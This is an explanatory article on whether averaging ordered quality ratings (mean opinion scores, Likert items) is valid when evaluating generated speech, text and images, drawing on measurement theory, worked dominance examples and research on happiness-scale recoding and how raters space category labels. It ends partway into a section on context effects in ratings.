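# Averaging Likert ratings in human evaluation of generated speech, text and images

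## Rating scales, mean opinion scores and ordinal data

A mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average of the ratings that a group of people give to something they have heard, read or looked at. Each person picks one of a few ordered categories, usually five, which the experimenter codes as whole numbers. The practice developed in telephone engineering, and researchers now use it to compare models that generate speech, text, images or video. Averaging treats the step from "poor" to "fair" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent", but the rating procedure does not establish that they are equal. Scientists have argued for nearly a century about how much this matters.

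### From a listener's choice to a score

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how good a new text-to-speech system sounds. A listener sits in a quiet room, hears one synthetic sentence through headphones, and chooses among five labels: bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. She chooses "good", and the experimenter records a 4. Another 24 people rate the same sentence. In total, one listener chooses "bad", one "poor", six "fair", eleven "good" and six "excellent". Writing $r_i$ for the code of listener $i$'s rating and $N$ for the number of ratings, the score is

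$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = \frac{1\times1 + 1\times2 + 6\times3 + 11\times4 + 6\times5}{25} = 3.80$$

A different group of 25 listeners would have produced a somewhat different number, so careful experimenters report a confidence interval as well. The usual 95% interval is

$$\text{MOS} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} = 3.80 \pm 1.96\times\frac{1.00}{5} = 3.80 \pm 0.39$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average (here it happens to be 1.00). If the laboratory repeated the test many times with fresh listeners, about 95% of the intervals it computed this way would contain the average for the whole population of listeners. For small groups, statisticians replace 1.96 with a slightly larger number from Student's t distribution. With 25 ratings that number is 2.064, and the interval widens to ±0.41.

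The confidence interval formula assumes that the ratings are independent. In practice, each listener usually rates many sentences, and forty ratings from one person carry less information than one rating from each of forty people. The formula also treats the codes 1 to 5 as fixed, so the interval accounts for uncertainty about which listeners took part but not about whether "good" should be coded as 4.

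Researchers call this design absolute category rating (ACR) because the listener judges each output alone. *Listening Experiments*, from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, describes the usual arrangements for testing telephone equipment: 20 to 100 listeners, sessions of 30 to 45 minutes with a break between them, and standard sentences with a balanced mix of speech sounds. The listeners respond with the five words, and researchers assign the integers afterwards, "for analysis purposes".

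### Where the numbers come from

Coding ordered answers as 1 to 5 is older than synthetic speech evaluation and goes back to the psychologist Rensis Likert, who in 1932 was looking for a quicker way to measure attitudes. Ferguson's *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* describes the method Likert set out to shorten, in which Thurstone and Chave asked a large number of judges to sort statements into piles that seemed equally far apart along the range of opinion. Likert did without the judges. He derived a value for each response from the respondents' own answers, in units of standard deviation, and also offered a simpler method, assigning the "arbitrary values, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5" to the degrees of agreement. These whole numbers put equal distances between the answers by convention, whereas the judges' sorting had been an attempt to measure the distances between statements.

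Likert intended analysts to add up a person's answers to a set of related statements, rather than read much into any single answer. With ten statements, each coded from 1 to 5, the total runs from 10 to 50. A question that a person answers by choosing one of several ordered categories is a Likert item, and the sum over several such items is a Likert scale. People also call a single item a "Likert scale", which causes confusion because the arguments for averaging differ in the two cases. A MOS averages many people's answers to one question, so it is not a Likert scale in the strict sense.

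Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, a review of statistical practice in research on human-computer interaction, find that researchers still dispute whether a sum of items can count as a proper measurement. There is much more agreement on single items, where most of the methodologists they cite advise against methods that assume equal steps. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, points out that adding up items may push the totals towards a bell-shaped distribution, but that this is no evidence that equal differences between totals represent equal differences in the attitude. Most evaluations of generated output ask about naturalness, fluency or overall quality with one item each and report each average separately, so the defence of sums doesn't apply to them. The practice is common, and for generated text alone, Amidei, Piwek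 and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences and found "a number of deviations from good practice".

The labels from "bad" to "excellent" have a separate origin in telephone testing. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, publishes recommendations for such tests. The main one for speech is *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), better known as P.800. It replaced an earlier recommendation, P.80, and is still in force. Engineers designed it to assess telephone transmission, but researchers also use the same five categories to rate synthetic voices.

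### Stevens's four types of scale

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from a dispute about whether sensations can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years from 1932 without reaching agreement. One member held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until someone could say what it meant to add two sensations. Stevens (1946) proposed a resolution in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He defined measurement broadly, as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", and sorted scales into four types. A scale's type depends on what an observer can establish about the objects, and determines which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

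| Scale | What the observer can establish | Recodings that lose nothing | Example | Statistics that become available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two objects are the same | Any swap of one label for another | Numbers on football players | Counts, most common category |
| Ordinal | Also which object has more | Any recoding that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
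| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Coefficient of variation |

The last column follows from the rule that a statistic suits a scale if it keeps its meaning under every recoding in the third column. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses the example of length, which can be recorded equally legitimately in inches or centimetres. A conclusion about length should therefore not depend on which unit is used.

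Recoding an interval scale doesn't change which of two averages is higher. If $x' = ax + b$, with $a$ positive, the new average is $a$ times the old average plus $b$, so a city that is warmer than another on average in Celsius is also warmer on average in Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows recoding by any increasing function $f$. The average of $f(x)$ generally differs from $f$ of the average, so recoding can change which of two averages is higher.

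Category ratings fit Stevens's description of an ordinal scale. A listener who rates one sentence "good" and another "fair" puts them in order, but no one asks her whether the gap between those two ratings equals the gap between "good" and "excellent".

Syiem and Velloso give an alternative set of codes that makes the consequence easy to see. Five ordered categories could carry the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 just as well as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, because both sets keep the order and order is all the categories contain. The steps between neighbours are now 1, 5, 9 and 25. Applied to the 25 ratings from the listening test, the new codes give

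$$\frac{1\times1 + 1\times2 + 6\times7 + 11\times16 + 6\times41}{25} = 18.68$$

With the usual codes, the sentence's average rating is 3.80, a little below "good", which is coded 4. With the alternative codes, the same listeners' judgments average 18.68, a little above "good", which is now coded 16. The median, the middle rating when all 25 are put in order, is "good" under both codings.

Nobody would choose the codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 in practice, and probably nobody believes that raters space the categories that way. The example shows only that the ratings alone can't rule out such spacing, so evidence about it has to come from another source.

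Stevens, who wrote the rule against averaging ordinal data, granted that most scales widely used in psychology were ordinal and that averaging them was, strictly, "illegal", but he saw no good purpose in outlawing a practice that often led to "fruitful results". He added that averages on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, which makes the problem one of degree. Critics such as Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his four scale types as a guide to data analysis at all.

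### Three questions about an average

People arguing about MOS often confuse three questions: whether the average describes anything, whether it ranks two systems correctly, and whether a significance test based on it is reliable. The answers can differ for the same set of ratings.

A MOS of 3.80 is the average of the numeric codes given to the ratings. An analyst who fixes the codes in advance and cares only about that average is making no mistake. Williams makes a similar objection to Stevens's rule, since a researcher may not care whether a result would hold under a different coding. The average becomes a problem when readers treat it as an amount of quality, because a rise from 3.0 to 3.5 need not be as large an improvement as a rise from 4.0 to 4.5. The same score can also stand for very different experiences. Five ratings of "fair" and twenty of "good" also average 3.80, although in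 that case nobody thought the sentence was bad or excellent.

Ranking two systems places fewer demands on the codes, because only the order of the two averages has to be right. Suppose an engineer improves a system and five listeners change their ratings from "good" to "excellent" while everyone else's stay the same. The average rises under any codes that keep the categories in order, even if the steps between them are unequal. The ranking can depend on the spacing when one system has more ratings at both ends of the scale. For example, the 25 mixed ratings from the listening test and the set of five "fair" and twenty "good" ratings both average 3.80 under the usual codes. Under the alternative codes, the mixed set averages 18.68 and the other set 14.20, because those codes give "excellent" such a high value.

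A significance test assesses whether an observed difference could easily have arisen by chance. It gives a false positive when it detects a difference between two systems that are equal. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of this, so a test that gives false positives in 15% of comparisons between equal systems is unreliable, even if each individual result looks sound. A test can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that it detects one, so at 80% power for a difference of a given size, one study in five will miss it.

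Williams gives a small example in which the choice of codes determines whether a result is significant. Two pet owners say they are "very satisfied" and "moderately satisfied" with life, and two people without pets say "moderately dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied". With the codes 1 to 4, a t test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, gives a p-value of .106, which is not significant. With the codes 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, the p-value falls below .001. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the answers, gives .33 both times. The codes are absurd and there are only four people, so the example doesn't show how often real studies reach wrong conclusions. It also makes the rank test look slightly better than it is, because with two people in each group that test can't produce a p-value below .33, however far apart the groups are.

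Williams argues that the t test does not directly assume an interval scale. Its assumptions concern how the errors are distributed, and it can validly test whether two average codes differ. The problem arises when a researcher uses the result to draw a conclusion about the quality that the codes are meant to measure. Syiem and Velloso cite earlier work in which treating ordinal answers as evenly spaced numbers produced both more false positives and more missed differences. For generated text, *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data* (2021) reports simulations in which models designed for ordinal ratings were better at detecting small differences between systems.

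Replacing parametric tests with non-parametric ones, as much of the advice on this subject recommends, does not by itself remove the assumption of equal steps between rating categories. A parametric method assumes that the data or the errors follow a particular kind of distribution, such as the normal distribution. Whether a method assumes equal steps is a separate matter, and Syiem and Velloso attribute some of the inconsistency in their field to confusing the two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a popular non-parametric choice when the same people rate both systems, starts by subtracting one rating's numeric code from the other's, so it relies on the distances between categories. A permutation test reshuffles the ratings between systems to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but if the gap is a difference between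 averages, the p-value still depends on the codes.

Collecting more ratings doesn't establish the spacing between the categories either. If 2,500 listeners answered in the same proportions, the confidence interval around 3.80 would shrink from ±0.39 to about ±0.04, but the alternative codes would still give a mean of 18.68.

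## When unequal spacing reverses a comparison of averages

Some rankings of two systems by average rating hold under any numeric codes that keep the categories in order, while others depend on the spacing between the codes. Readers can check by hand whether a ranking depends on spacing if they know the share of each system's ratings in each category.

### The difference in averages, gap by gap

Let the five categories have codes $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_5$. The gap between neighbouring codes is $g_i = c_{i+1} - c_i$, for $i = 1, \dots, 4$. Under the usual coding, every gap is 1. Let $F(k)$ be the cumulative share, the proportion of a system's ratings that fall in category $k$ or lower.

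Every rating contributes at least $c_1$ to the average. A rating above category 1 contributes a further $g_1$, a rating above category 2 another $g_2$ on top of that, and so on. Since a proportion $1 - F(k)$ of the ratings lie above category $k$,

$$\text{mean} = c_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\,[1 - F(k)]$$

Subtracting system B's average from system A's cancels $c_1$ and the 1s, which leaves

$$\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\,[F_B(k) - F_A(k)]$$

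Each bracket compares the two systems at one cut through the scale, and is positive when more of A's ratings than of B's lie above category $k$. The brackets are calculated from the ratings, but the gaps depend on which numeric codes someone chose for the categories.

If no bracket is negative and at least one is positive, A stochastically dominates B, meaning that A's share of ratings at or below each category is never larger than B's and is smaller for at least one category. The gaps between codes are always positive, so the sum is positive whatever their sizes. A therefore has the higher average under equal spacing, under the codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, and under any other codes that keep the categories in order.

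If system A has a larger share of ratings above one cut and system B has a larger share above another, their cumulative shares cross, and which system has the higher average depends on the numbers assigned to the categories. Widening the gap between those numbers enough at any cut where one system leads will give that system the higher average.

### Two systems with nearly equal scores

Suppose listeners rate two speech systems, A and B. Half of A's ratings are "excellent", but a fifth are "poor" or "bad". B gets few ratings of "excellent", "poor" or "bad", and 60% of its ratings are "good".

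| Category | A's share | B's share | $F_A(k)$ | $F_B(k)$ | $F_B(k) - F_A(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Bad | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 2 Poor | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 3 Fair | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 4 Good | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| 5 Excellent | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

With equal gaps the last column adds up to 0.05, so A wins by 3.90 to 3.85. B is ahead at the three lower cuts, and A's lead comes entirely from the cut between "good" and "excellent". Fixing the other gaps at 1 and letting the top one vary gives

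$$\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B = -0.30 + 0.35\,g_4$$

which reaches zero at $g_4 = 0.30/0.35 \approx 0.86$. If the step from "good" to "excellent" is worth less than about 86% of each other step, B has the higher average. B also overtakes A if the step from "bad" to "poor" alone grows beyond 1.5, or the step from "poor" to "fair" beyond 1.33.

Anyone can run this check on published shares by adding up each system's shares from the bottom of the scale and subtracting one system's cumulative shares from the other's. If the four differences all have the same sign, the order of the averages doesn't depend on the spacing. If they don't, we can measure how fragile the order is by letting each gap lie anywhere between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. The order can flip once $\delta$ exceeds the absolute value of the sum of the differences, divided by the sum of their absolute values. Here that is 0.05/0.65,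 or about 0.08, so changing each gap by 8% in the least favourable direction is enough.

A third system, C, has shares of 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, and an average of 3.75. A dominates C, because their cumulative shares are equal at the bottom two cuts and A leads at the other two. A's average therefore stays higher than C's under every possible spacing, even though its lead with equal spacing, 0.15, is not a large difference in MOS.

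Published shares are estimates, so one stray "bad" rating can make two curves cross at the bottom of the scale, and a small sample can show dominance by chance. The check accounts for uncertainty about the codes but not for sampling error, which needs the usual methods.

### The same dispute over happiness surveys

Economists have argued over this at length because national surveys ask people to rate their happiness or satisfaction using three to eleven ordered categories, and researchers compare the averages. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, showed how sensitive such comparisons can be to recoding. Their 2015 working paper derives the difference-in-means formula for a continuous scale, where the slope of the coding function replaces the gaps, and extends the crossing condition to regression coefficients.

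Schroeder and Yitzhaki changed the spacing of the answers in a well-known study of life satisfaction among West German workers from 1992 to 1997. The study had found that treating the answers as ordered categories or as evenly spaced numbers made little difference. With the standard 11-point coding, satisfaction rose with household income and fell slightly with the number of children. When Schroeder and Yitzhaki compressed the differences among low levels of satisfaction and stretched those at the top, satisfaction appeared to fall with income and rise with the number of children. In an analysis that compared each person only with themselves in other years, satisfaction rose with income under both codings.

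They also counted how often cumulative shares cross in real data. In comparisons of satisfaction with various parts of life, the shares crossed in 24 of 42 cases between German and non-German residents, and in 41 of 42 between men and women. For mathematics scores in an international school test, they crossed in 273 of 561 pairs of countries. Crossing is therefore common, but these counts probably overstate the practical danger. Where two groups are nearly alike, as men and women may be here, their shares are so close that sampling noise could make them cross. A crossing also doesn't show how unevenly the codes must be spaced before the order of the averages reverses.

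Schroeder and Yitzhaki also point out that the standard ordered logit, a regression model for ordered categories, can't reveal a crossing because it assumes that one group dominates the other. Researchers often defend averaging by showing that this model gives the same answer, but that agreement doesn't rule out a crossing. In yearly comparisons of German and non-German residents from 2005 to 2012, the model showed a significant difference in five years, and the actual distributions crossed in three of those five.

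Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, press a more radical objection. "Very happy" covers a range of feelings, and the people who choose it are not all equally happy. Dominance in the reported categories therefore does not guarantee dominance in the happiness underneath. An earlier draft (2016) gives this example:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
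| Group 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Group 2 dominates in the categories, so no recoding of the three answers can put group 1 ahead. But if underlying happiness is normally distributed in each group and the thresholds between answers are set at 0 and 1, the shares imply an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59 for group 1, against 0.60 and 0.68 for group 2. Because group 2 is more spread out, the two cumulative curves cross at about the 13th percentile, so there is some way of stretching the scale that reverses the order of the averages.

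Bond and Lang replace happiness $X$ with $-e^{-cX}$, which stretches the unhappy end of the scale, and a larger $c$ stretches it more. For these two groups, the averages tie when $c$ is about 1.75. The resulting distribution is a little less skewed than that of American incomes, and its long tail is on the unhappy side. With two normal distributions, a transformation of this kind can always reverse the comparison unless the standard deviations are exactly equal, and standard deviations estimated from large samples almost never are.

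The empirical appendix (2018) applies the method to nine well-known findings, and none holds without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. One is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans did not report being happier as the country grew richer. Under a normal distribution, average happiness falls slightly as national income rises. The relation turns positive once $c$ passes 0.68 in the left-skewed direction, but it is statistically significant at the 5% level only once $c$ reaches 2.25, where happiness is slightly more skewed than income.

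The appendix also ranks 59 countries by happiness. Nigeria comes first if happiness has a long upper tail and last if it has a long lower tail. In a study of what makes nations unhappy, a percentage point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation if happiness is normally distributed, but exactly as much as one point if the distribution has a modest right skew.

Bond and Lang's objection also applies to synthetic speech. "Excellent" may cover both a voice that is merely free of faults and one that a listener takes for a human being. Because A dominates C, A has a higher average code under any spacing. But concluding that A also has higher average quality requires a further assumption about how quality is distributed within the categories.

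### How extreme the recoding has to be

Researchers replying to these papers mostly accept the mathematics and ask whether anyone answers surveys in the way a reversal requires. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue that people use response scales in a roughly linear way, with nearly equal steps. In German data, they find that reversals are impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables. They also point out that a reversal is possible only if the variable under study has different effects at different points of the happiness distribution. The comparison of systems A and B meets this condition, because switching from B to A produces more "excellent" ratings and more "bad" ones.

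"Implausible" needs a measure, and Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, propose one. They hold the total length of the scale fixed and compute

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible variance of the gaps}}}$$

$C$ is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale, in which case only one boundary between categories matters. For the codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, $C$ is about 0.53. Kaiser and Lepinteur used four methods to measure how British respondents space an 11-point scale and obtained values between 0.105 and 0.151, although the methods differed on which steps were wider. They treat values up to 0.15 as plausible and values above 0.30 as unlikely.

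They then recomputed 28,513 regression coefficients from 72 economics papers on wellbeing and searched for the mildest recoding that would change each result. If any order-preserving codes are allowed, about 60% of the coefficients can change sign. With $C$ limited to 0.15, the figure drops to 18%. Coefficients that were significant at the 5% level and that the papers used to support their conclusions almost never changed sign under a plausible recoding. These percentages describe a worst case, because a result counts as reversible if even one permitted recoding reverses it.

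Statistical significance was less stable. Plausible recodings could make 30% of the non-significant results significant and 8% of the significant ones non-significant. About 95% of results with p-values below .001 stayed below .05 under every possible recoding, but those with p-values between .01 and .05 were fragile.

The relative sizes of effects were the least robust to recoding. In ordinary comparisons between people, the effect of unemployment on wellbeing was 2.37 times that of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income, with the opposite sign. Plausible recodings gave ratios from 1.32 to 3.29. The abstract of a later version of *Measuring the unmeasurable?*, with more than 40,000 estimates, gives a more favorable account of significance, describing both signs and significance as largely robust, but reaches the same conclusion about relative sizes.

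The three questions about an average have different answers on this evidence. Rankings mostly stay the same under plausible spacing, at least where the difference was clear to begin with. Significant results remain significant when the original p-value was very small. There is little support for treating the average as an amount of something, since a claim that one improvement is twice as large as another can be false under spacing that respondents may well use.

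Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested Bond and Lang's concern about differences within categories. After choosing a category, respondents marked where they stood within it, and regressions on these finer answers gave nearly the same coefficients. Across this and three other data sets, they found evidence of a problem for two of 42 coefficients. This is reassuring about life satisfaction, but the comparison treats the finer answers as evenly spaced and uses them as a proxy for satisfaction itself.

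System A's lead over system B disappears or reverses if the top gap shrinks from 1 to 0.86, a change of about 0.04 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure. That is well under half of the smallest unevenness they found, so the lead deserves little weight. The comparison is loose, because their respondents rated their lives, height and weight on an 11-point scale, and listeners may space five labelled categories differently.

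In Kaiser and Lepinteur's regressions, significant results were generally harder to reverse, but among results with equally strong test statistics, those from larger samples were easier to reverse. This matters for large evaluations because a large sample can make a tiny difference significant, and a slight change in spacing can reverse a tiny difference. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) takes a similar approach, testing whether estimates hold up across a range of plausible recodings.

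### The case for averaging anyway

The best-known defence of averaging is a story that the psychologist Lord published in 1953 and Lewis and Sauro retell in *Why You Should Not Compute Medians for Individual Rating Scales*. A machine at a university hands out football shirt numbers at random. The first-year players complain that theirs are too low and suspect the second-years of tampering. A professor takes the question to a statistician, who computes the average (54.3) and standard deviation (16.0) of all the numbers and concludes that the first-years' average is too low to be due to chance. When the professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels and not even ordinal, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

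The statistician is right, because the complaint was about the numbers themselves, and a test on their average can show that the machine favoured one group. Lord's story therefore supports using a significance test to check whether two sets of codes differ by more than chance. It does not support ranking two systems by quality, since nobody in the story claims that a player with a higher number is a better player.

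Suppose systems A and B each collected 4,000 independent ratings in exactly the proportions in the table. Under the usual codes, A leads by 0.05, about 2.0 standard errors, which is just significant at the 5% level. If the top gap is 0.7, B leads by 0.055, about 2.4 standard errors, which is also significant. Both results are correct, because each test compares averages under its own codes. Kaiser and Lepinteur warn against calling such changes false positives or false negatives, since those terms refer to errors from sampling under one fixed coding.

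Lewis and Sauro add a practical argument that the median, the usual substitute for the average, is worse. They asked shoppers to rate the usefulness of eleven clothing apps on a five-point scale. Ten of the medians were 4 and the other was 5, while the averages ran from 3.57 to 4.64. With 11 to 30 ratings per app, some of the spread in the averages must be noise, but the medians are too coarse to rank the apps.

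They also point out that rank-based tests use averages too, because they average ranks. That is true, but ranks don't depend on the codes. Lewis and Sauro advise comparing averages but avoiding claims about equal differences or ratios. This is sensible where one product dominates another, but it is too permissive for a pair like A and B, because even the claim that A is ahead depends on the spacing.

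Others dispute the premise of Stevens's rules that a set of numbers has a fixed scale type. Velleman and Wilkinson argued in 1993 that the type depends on the question an analyst wants to answer with the numbers. Shirt numbers identify players during a match, but for someone checking the machine that issues them, they are simply numbers. On this view, no one can rule out an average from the rating form alone, so analysts have to say what the average is for.

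Williams finds an inconsistency in Stevens's definitions. Stevens required a procedure for determining whether two differences are equal, but did not require the procedure to be any good. By his definition, asking an audience whether the gap in quality between *Saw IV* and *Maid in Manhattan* is larger than the gap between *Maid in Manhattan* and *The Godfather* would measure film quality on an interval scale. If such a procedure is enough to make a scale interval, that classification is a poor basis for deciding which calculations to permit.

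Williams would rather have researchers examine the assumptions of the particular analysis. The assumption that effects follow a straight line causes no trouble with only two systems, because a straight line always fits two averages. Another assumption can fail even with two systems, because a five-category scale has a ceiling. A listener who finds one sentence excellent and the next one better still must give both the same rating. The ratings then understate the quality of the best outputs, and more so for the better system. This can distort both the estimated difference and the error rate of a test, so dropping Stevens's rules does not make every average of ratings valid.

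Downey (2024), in *The mean of a Likert scale?*, is more concerned with whether the average describes anything. His example of a reasonable average comes from a US survey in which people place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The answers have one peak, at "moderate", and their distribution has kept roughly the same shape for decades. Downey also checked the spacing by counting each person's conservative answers to 15 other questions on which liberals and conservatives tend to disagree. The average count rose in nearly a straight line along the seven points, which suggests that equal steps are not a bad approximation for that scale.

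His counterexample is a question from the same survey about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. With "other" excluded, the average answer lies between "almost always wrong" and "sometimes wrong". Only about 11% of respondents chose either answer, and nearly everyone else chose "always wrong" or "not wrong at all". Downey instead reports the share who chose "not wrong at all", 30%.

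His condition about shape also matters for ranking. When a whole distribution moves up the scale and keeps its shape, the cumulative shares tend not to cross, and if they don't cross, unequal spacing cannot reverse the order of the averages. Systems A and B don't meet this condition, because A's ratings spread towards both ends while B's cluster around "good". Bar charts of the two sets of ratings would have shown the risk of a reversal without any algebra.

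### Equal codes as a declared value judgment

An evaluator can also defend the codes 1 to 5 as a decision about how much each category is worth, rather than as a measurement of anyone's perceptions. Equal spacing is then a policy that moving one rating from "good" to "excellent" exactly offsets moving another from "poor" to "bad".

Bond and Lang, although they criticize averaging, note that stretching the unhappy end of a happiness scale has the same effect as adopting a social welfare function, a rule for adding up people's wellbeing, that gives more weight to the least happy. They suggest it makes sense that unemployment looks worse under such a rule, since the people it hurts most are probably near the bottom. Seth and Yalonetzky (2020), in *Prioritarian evaluation of well-being with an ordinal variable*, derive scoring rules that give different degrees of priority to people in the worse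 categories. They also derive dominance conditions that test whether a comparison holds for a given degree of priority.

A hospital that wants a speech system to read out medication instructions may care far more about avoiding "bad" sentences than about getting "excellent" ones. A film studio that generates twenty versions of a line and keeps the best may care mostly about the top of the scale. Suppose the hospital makes each step on the scale a tenth smaller than the one below it, giving gaps of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. B's average is then about 0.02 higher than A's. If each step is only a twentieth smaller, A still leads by about 0.01.

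When an evaluator declares a scoring rule, the average describes the evaluator's own score. Ranking A above B then means that A is better by that rule, and a significance test on the score tests what the evaluator cares about. However, the evaluator can no longer present the result as a measurement of how listeners perceive the voices. The evaluator should also declare the rule before collecting ratings, because with systems as close as A and B, someone who sees the shares first can choose plausible values that make their preferred system win.

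## Experiments on how raters space and use the categories

System A's lead over system B disappears if listeners treat the step from "good" to "excellent" as about 14% smaller than the others. Engineers have tried to measure these steps by asking people what the category words mean and by studying how people use the categories to rate real sounds and pictures. The results conflict, and people also use the categories differently depending on the other recordings in the test.

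### Placing the words on a line

In a graphic-scaling experiment, people mark where the words "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" belong on a line from the worst imaginable quality to the best possible. If the marks are evenly spaced, the codes 1 to 5 fit the words' meanings. Participants don't hear recordings or look at pictures, so the experiment only measures how they understand the words.

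*Graphic Scaling of Qualitative Terms* (1986) studied the words used to rate picture and sound quality in five areas of the United States and, in Italian, in Rome. Its abstract describes the intervals between the words as "regular" but concludes that the scales are ordinal, and recommends other scales for anyone interested in distances. This is puzzling, because equal intervals would have supported the opposite conclusion. "Regular" may mean that the pattern was much the same everywhere, since the meanings varied only slightly with region and culture, or it may be a slip for "irregular". *On the Use of Graphic Scales in Modern Listening Tests* (Zielinski, Brooks and Rumsey, 2007) concludes from the literature that the distances between neighbouring labels are often unequal, and that the ITU's quality scale is particularly uneven. For example, English speakers tend to place "bad" and "poor"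 close together.

The spacing of the terms differs in other languages. *The Validity of CCIR Quality Indicators Along a Graphical Scale* (1996) found that the Dutch translations of the standard terms did not divide the line into equal intervals. People also disagreed widely about where each term belonged, so no single set of codes can suit everyone. The paper calls averaging such scores "highly questionable" and proposes an ordinal scale with ten terms. *Graphic Scaling and Validity of Japanese Descriptive Terms Used in Subjective-Evaluation Tests* (1993) found almost uniform intervals in Japanese. The codes 1 to 5 may therefore suit Japanese viewers better than Dutch ones, which would make scores from the two countries harder to compare.

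*Studies toward the unification of picture assessment methodology* (1990), from the ITU's radio branch (ITU-R), describes equal steps between categories as an approximation and warns that results could misstate the size of differences by as much as 50%. Laboratories ranked the systems in the same order, but their absolute scores differed too much to compare high-quality systems across sites.

### Rating sounds with the same words

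Zielinski and colleagues ran three listening tests to measure how much uneven labels distort ratings. They expected a clear distortion, but listeners used the scales almost linearly. The researchers suggest that listeners may ignore what the labels mean.

This is plausible, because placing "poor" on a line requires thinking about the word, while a listener rating a sound mainly has to show that it was worse than one recording and better than another. A row of evenly spaced positions is convenient for that, and "poor" then becomes the name of the second position from the bottom. The three tests used graphic scales, which show the listener a line with labels along it. In an absolute category rating test, a listener may see only five words, so she has less to guide her rating if she ignores their meanings.

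In a similar check, the Japanese researchers had viewers rate high-definition television pictures with different amounts of random noise, using a related five-grade scale for impairments. They then estimated the spacing of the grades from the ratings, and it matched the spacing people had given the labels. This match doesn't show that viewers pay attention to the labels, because the Japanese labels were almost evenly spaced and viewers who ignored them could have produced the same result. A language with clearly uneven labels would make a better test.

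There are some signs that labels affect ratings. *ODAQ* (2024), a collection of audio recordings with quality ratings, includes scores from laboratories in the United States and Germany. The listeners took a MUSHRA test, in which they compared several versions of the same recording and rated each from 0 to 100 on a scale marked with the five quality words. The versions included an unlabelled copy of the original and deliberately degraded copies, called anchors. American listeners scored the anchors about 6 to 12 points higher than German listeners. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have had different attitudes to the labels. However, for one processing method the two laboratories' averages matched almost perfectly at every quality level, which is hard to explain by language alone.

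Kaiser and Lepinteur have since measured the spacing of a numbered scale more directly. In April 2026, they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then drag a slider for each number to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that nobody could produce equal spacing by leaving them alone. After excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks and correcting for incomplete adjustment of the sliders, the researchers found an average of 0.174 on their 0-to-1 measure of unevenness. The random starting positions would have averaged about 0.3.

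About 36% of those who passed the checks said they wanted perfectly equal steps, and very few were above 0.5. Three other methods gave mostly lower averages, between 0.12 and 0.17, although one based on people's ratings of their own weight reached 0.235 in one survey. These results are slightly less reassuring than the earlier British ones. Kaiser and Lepinteur now use 0.15 to 0.20 as the typical range. Within it, about 25% of the published wellbeing coefficients they examined can change sign, up from 18% under their earlier limit of 0.15. The significant results behind the papers' conclusions still almost never change sign.

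The pattern of wide and narrow steps differed from person to person and had little to do with age, income or other characteristics. This strengthens the case for averaging, because such differences partly cancel out across a large group of raters. Unevenness that most raters shared would not cancel out, and the experiment can't rule this out for the labels "bad" to "excellent" because it tested numbers.

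### How other recordings change the ratings

Listeners tend to use the whole scale even when everything they hear is good. Researchers call this range-equalizing bias, or the "rubber ruler" effect, because the scale seems to stretch or shrink to fit the recordings.

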